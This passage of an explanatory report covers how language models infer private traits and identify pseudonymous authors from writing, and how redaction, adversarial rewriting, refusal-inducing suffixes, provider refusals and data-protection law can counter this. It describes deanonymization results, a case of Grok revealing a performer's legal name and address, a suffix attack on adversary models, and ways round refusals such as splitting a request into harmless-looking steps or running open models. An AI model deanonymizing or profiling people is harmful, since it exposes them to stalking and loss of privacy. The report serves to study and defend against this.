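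Results on Reddit varied in the same way. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 recent comments. It was right for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there at all. Ordinary comments already show a username, so the danger is greatest for someone who has a well-known account and writes under a second one.

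Longer reasoning helped most with people who were slightly familiar to the model. On 19 Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest. The model's stated confidence also helped identify correct answers. On the public texts, which included papers and stories as well as Reddit comments, it reported at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct, so an adversary could keep only those answers and trust most of them.

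Even in this test, a model could look up an answer if it had access to account details. In an early run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. The researchers ran nearly all their later tests through a connection that didn't expose account details.

### Reported uses outside the laboratory

These tools have already exposed people's identities outside research. CyberScoop reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave out the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. She said her legal name became public only after Grok revealed it, and that other AI tools then spread it across the internet. A model would ordinarily have to look up or remember a name and address, so the case is poor evidence of inference from writing.

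Companies are also automating the search. In September 2026, the facial-recognition company Clearview was testing a tool that turns a face match into a search for possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. Because the search starts with a photograph, it could find people who have never posted anything themselves.

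## What can prevent the inference

Writers can remove revealing cues before they share a text, companies can train models to refuse to infer traits, and the law can restrict who makes or uses such inferences. Differentially private training does little to prevent the inference, because the cues are in the text that the adversary gives the model.

### Redaction

Redaction means deleting or masking names, places, dates and other explicit identifiers. Staab and colleagues tried it on their set of Reddit profiles with a commercial tool from Microsoft. The tool put asterisks in place of every location, person, organization, event, date, age, number and sum of money it detected, and also masked words such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%.

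The tool helped least where the cues were subtle. Across the five traits it was meant to cover, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% when the writer had stated the trait outright, but only from 78% to 64% at hardness 3. At hardness 5, GPT-4 got eight of 13 labels right, down from nine. Because the tool looks for certain types of word, it can find "Melbourne" but would not mask "hook turn".

Redaction did even worse in a more recent test. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) ran Microsoft's tool on 723 invented comments and had GLM-5, a newer Chinese model, try to infer private facts from them. Redaction lowered the model's accuracy from 62% to 61%.

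Masking named entities also gives little protection against agents that can search the web. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) had a model write interviews based on public information about real people, then asked other models to identify those people. On 143 interviews where at least one model had already identified the person, masking the named entities lowered the average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of the masked interviews. A job, a project and a span of years can be enough to identify someone even if the text contains almost no names.

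Masking can also make a text useless for its purpose. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a tool masked the amounts in a question about the euro rising against the dollar. The model began reasoning correctly, but without the numbers it reached the opposite conclusion.

### Adversarial anonymization

Adversarial anonymization uses a language model's inferences about a writer to decide what to change in a text. One model, the adversary, tries to infer the writer's traits and gives its reasons. A second model rewrites the passages that support those inferences, usually by making them more general. The two models repeat these steps on the new version until the adversary can no longer infer the traits or they reach a set number of rounds.

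*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) shows why the repetition matters with the comment "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25". The second sentence states the writer's age, and the first implies a birth year of about 1998, because the first iPhone came out in 2007. A conventional score for redaction tools would give 50% to a tool that masked one of these clues, although the adversary could still infer the age from the other. In the loop, the adversary would find the remaining clue in the next round.

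The test used 426 of the Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 as both rewriter and adversary. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the labeled traits from the original text and 66.3% after redaction with Microsoft's tool. Three rounds of adversarial anonymization lowered this to 45.3%, and five rounds to 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the text five times without the adversary's feedback, the result was less private than after two rounds with it.

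The method worked best on precise facts. After three rounds, GPT-4 inferred only 1.3% of the cities, compared with 24.6% after redaction, but it still inferred 46.1% of the locations labeled only by country. In a study with 50 participants, most raters considered 93% of the rewritten texts usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the redacted ones.

Some of the adversary's remaining correct guesses came from the topic alone. If someone writes about which shade of lipstick to wear, GPT-4 may still guess "woman" even after a rewriter removes every mention of the writer's sex. The writer could prevent that guess only by writing about a different topic.

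The main objection is that the loop removes only what its own adversary detects. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee anonymity against a more capable model. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh saw the problem while training a small model to anonymize text. When they penalized the model only for the adversary's correct guesses, it learned to disguise cues just enough to mislead that adversary, and the stronger GLM-5 recovered them. Penalizing it for all the adversary's confident guesses, right or wrong, made it delete the cues.

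Their small model, which has 8 billion parameters, also runs on the user's own computer, so people can anonymize private text without first sending it to a commercial model. The table shows its results on the 723 comments, along with GLM-5's judgments of how much of the meaning survived.

| Version of the text | Adversary's accuracy | Meaning preserved (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 |
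| Redacted with Microsoft's tool | 61.0% | 0.94 |
| Adversarial anonymization with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 |
| Small local model, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 |
| Small local model, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 |

The most private version lost more than half of the meaning by this measure, so the adversary's accuracy was low partly because it had less text to work from. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that repeated rewriting with small local models is prone to this kind of collapse. Income was also hard to hide. The adversary inferred it correctly 56% of the time from the original comments and 54% of the time from the most private version, perhaps because income has only a few categories and is easy to guess.

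### Making the adversary's model refuse

Yan and colleagues combined rewriting with a defense that directly targets the adversary's model. Their rewriting method, TRACE, finds the words most likely to reveal a trait by using attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each word. A model also generates the steps it would use to infer the trait, and a rewriter then changes the words those steps depend on.

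The other part, RPS, adds a short string of characters to the end of the text without changing the writer's own words. A program repeatedly replaces parts of this suffix at random and keeps the changes that make the target model more likely to begin its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On four open models, the two parts together cut accuracy from around 50% to below 5%. Most of the drop came from the suffix. With Llama-2 7B as the adversary, the suffix alone cut accuracy on one dataset from 53.7% to 1.7%, while rewriting alone cut it to about 20%.

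Yan and colleagues calculated that an adversary who guessed at random after each refusal would bring the success rate back up to between 13% and 16%.

They also tested the suffix, without the rewriting, against adversaries who suspected it was there. Deleting the last 8 to 64 characters raised accuracy to 27.4% on Llama-2 7B, but only to 0.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. Having GPT-4o clean the text first raised it to 23.6% on Llama-2 7B and 33.9% on Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are well below the 54% to 57% for undefended text. But the suffix leaves every cue in the text, so an adversary who removed it completely should get the original accuracy back.

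An adversary can get around the suffix more easily by switching models, because the writer has to choose a suffix without knowing which model will be used. A suffix tuned on three Llama models did hold accuracy below 7% on two newer ones, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5 tended to answer anyway, so the researchers tried to steer it toward a false answer instead. Finding a suffix also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, so the researchers could use only the rewriting against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models still inferred 24% to 42% of the traits, depending on the dataset and on which model did the rewriting.

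### How well people protect themselves

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 people in the United States to judge short invented comments, each of which let a model infer one trait. The participants recognized the exposed trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

The researchers then told the participants which trait the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it to hide the trait. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded with 50%. Rescriber is a tool built to remove explicit personal details. Among the comments in which it found something to change, it hid the trait in 24% when it replaced the details with placeholders and in 12% when it made them more general. People would probably do worse on their own messages, since nobody would tell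 them which trait was exposed.

One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch said to wander the ornate halls of the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, so a model could still infer Munich. A participant prevented the inference by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man.

Participants paraphrased more often than they used any other strategy, but paraphrasing often kept the revealing fact. In a sample of 124 rewrites, 37% of those that used paraphrasing worked, compared with 63% for deleting details, 67% for generalizing them and 71% for adding ambiguity. The researchers had tried to pick equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites, so these figures overstate how often each strategy works and are more useful for comparing the strategies.

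Many people may not want to make the effort to prevent the inference. After learning what a model could infer, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four comments they saw, while 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four. The comments were not about the participants themselves, which may have made the risk seem less serious.

### Why rewriting has limits

Rewriting a text to hide private facts has to work against later models as well as current ones, because anyone can copy a public post and analyze it years later. In the Reddit test by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 named the author of 31% of the comments, while Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, named 17%. Deleting old posts does not remove what models have already learned from them.

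Rewriting also helps least when the writer is already very familiar to the model. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 named 32 of the writers from the original stories and 27.5 on average from the rewritten ones.

Some cues can't be removed without losing the point of the message. The Melbourne commuter could write "turn" instead of "hook turn" and still complain about the intersection, but someone asking how to make a hook turn has to specify the kind of turn. Similarly, a patient who wants advice about a rare illness has to describe it. Such people can instead use a separate account or a local model.

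### Getting models to refuse

In 2023, models rarely refused to infer traits. Staab and colleagues recorded refusal rates of 0% for Meta's and OpenAI's models, 2.8% for Anthropic's and 10.7% for Google's. Many of the refusals by Google's models were on comments about sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter.

Providers have since written rules against some of this. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit classifying people by their behavior or personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes. But a written rule doesn't ensure that the model refuses. In November 2026, Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 declined under 2% of requests to name a text's author, and the other models they tested declined even less often. Naming an author is a different task from inferring age or income, but at least as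 invasive.

Whether a model answers also depends on how people access it. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Claude Code, but for only 14 when they used the developer API. Models can refuse more often on other tasks. *MultiPriv* (2025) reports moderate to high refusal rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 on requests to extract private information from images, and low rates for the open model Qwen3-VL.

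Explicitly telling models not to identify the people in Wen and Li's interviews cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any change to the text achieved. Two configurations stopped naming people altogether, but Llama 4 Maverick correctly named slightly more people than it had without the instruction. Of the responses that withheld a name, 58% still described the person's distinguishing details, and 37% came after the model had already found the name in its search. One response described a research fellow in biochemical engineering at two named institutions, enough detail for anyone to look the person up.

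It is hard to make a model refuse only harmful requests because they can look innocent, like the guessing game in Staab and colleagues' prompt. An adversary can also divide the work into steps that each look harmless. Wen and Li had a model extract details of an interviewee's work, then search for publications that matched, without asking it to identify anyone. Refusing all such requests would also block adversarial anonymization, which needs a model to infer the traits it is supposed to hide.

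A blanket ban on attribute inference would rule out uses meant to protect people as well as harmful ones. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT to apply stricter content limits to accounts that probably belong to people under 18. The system uses signals such as the age of the account, the times of day when the person is active and the age they have stated. An adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error by verifying their age, for example with a selfie, but this means handing over more personal data.

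Adversaries can also avoid a provider's safeguards by running an open model themselves, because they can then choose its instructions and train it not to refuse. Two of the five most accurate configurations in Wen and Li's main test used open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

### What the law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Staab and colleagues point out that this definition covers all eight traits in their Reddit study. It can also cover guesses, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person.

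Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals traits such as political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published declarations of interests online, including the names of spouses and partners. The EU Court of Justice held that publishing these names counted as processing sensitive data under Article 9, because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from them. In C-252/21 (2023), a case involving Meta, the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

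By this reasoning, a company that uses a model to guess its customers' sexual orientation from their messages needs an Article 9 exception even if the guesses are often wrong. Age, income and location are not on Article 9's list, so inferring them needs only an ordinary legal basis.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for an organization that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. This could put some profiles of pseudonymous users outside the GDPR, although deanonymization with language models makes it harder to argue that identification is unlikely. An earlier leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, which would have undercut the Lithuanian ruling, but the Commission left that change out of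 its proposal. The proposed changes need approval from the European Parliament and the Council.

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or behavior. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business for their data are entitled to see these inferences, even if the business generated them itself or drew them from public sources. The act also lets people limit certain uses of their sensitive information, but only if the business uses that information to infer characteristics about them.

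Both laws work better against companies than against individuals. California's applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, and the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. Someone who runs an open model at home to profile a former partner may fall outside both, and the victim may never find out. Other laws, such as stalking laws, may apply once the profiler acts on the results.

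In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that data protection law gives people too little control over what companies infer about them. They propose a new right covering high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and affect important decisions. Before making such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

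Requiring inferences to be reasonable would address a gap in accuracy rules, since a correct inference about someone's health may still be an unacceptable reason to reject their job application. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable. Regulators can test whether a method is reliable, but whether an insurer may infer illness from someone's writing is a question of values, on which a company, its customers and a court may disagree.
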